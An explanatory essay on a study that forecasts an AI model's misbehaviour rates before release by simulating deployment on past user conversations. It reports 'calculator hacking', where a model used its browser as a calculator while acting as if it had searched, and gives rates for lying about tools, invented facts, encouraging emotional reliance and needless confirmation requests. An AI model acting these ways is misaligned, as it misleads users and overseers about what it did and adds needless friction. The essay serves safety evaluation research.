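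In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method for predicting a new model's safety without a trial with users. They take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, from people who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying information. They cut each conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automatic audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and model graders count the known kinds. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

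The audit's main discovery was "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. A test that checked only the final number could easily have passed such an answer. OpenAI later tested for this behaviour in its deception tests for GPT-5.4.

OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), says in one place that the method "was able to surface" this behaviour before release, and in another that it "would have" done so. The second wording is accurate, because Williams and colleagues ran the analysis after GPT-5.1 was already in use. They call the result limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

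In a stricter test, Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4, from March 2026, would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They registered their first forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April, before looking at the results from real use. The revised forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The table shows some of them, in cases per 100,000 replies.

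| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

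The method correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. Its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, and assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been much closer. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were more accurate than that assumption in 11 but no better on average. They were more useful where behaviour changed substantially, coming closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

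Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with prompts that OpenAI had selected because earlier models had handled them badly. Across three releases, they examined 13 large changes in how often models produced forbidden content. The simulation predicted the direction of 12, and the selected prompts predicted the direction of seven. Prompts that caused past failures need not resemble what users will ask next.

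To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from the period when it was in use and compared the simulated replies with the real ones. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the live system. With a perfect simulation of that system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. As with Anthropic's routing fault, tests with suitable inputs could still mislead because they ran under conditions that differed from those of the live system.

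Tools make those surroundings hard to copy. A model that writes software may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI staff. A third model, asked to tell simulated sessions from real ones, chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time. Its error rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and records of earlier tool use.

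Real conversations also give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 per cent of real ones and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent for six groups of conventional tests.

### Where the work goes

OpenAI staff maintain prepared test sets and spend what the company calls significant time talking to each new model. OpenAI says that writing prompts and building settings for conventional tests takes much more manual work than simulating a release. The simulation requires a lot of software development at first, but the company can then reuse conversations and graders and extend coverage mainly by adding computing power. People still define each kind of misbehaviour and check that the graders recognise it. OpenAI gives no hours or costs for either approach, and one company's description is weak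 evidence of how other teams divide their time.

Most teams also lack a million recent conversations. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough for outsiders to roughly estimate a chatbot's failure rates, but a company that makes medical scanners or driving systems would need its own records.

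OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The audit may also miss misbehaviour that is in the sample, because it relies on models to recognise it, and those models sometimes need to be able to read the tested model's reasoning. Past conversations also contain no requests that depend on unreleased features, so someone still has to imagine those requests and write the tests by hand.
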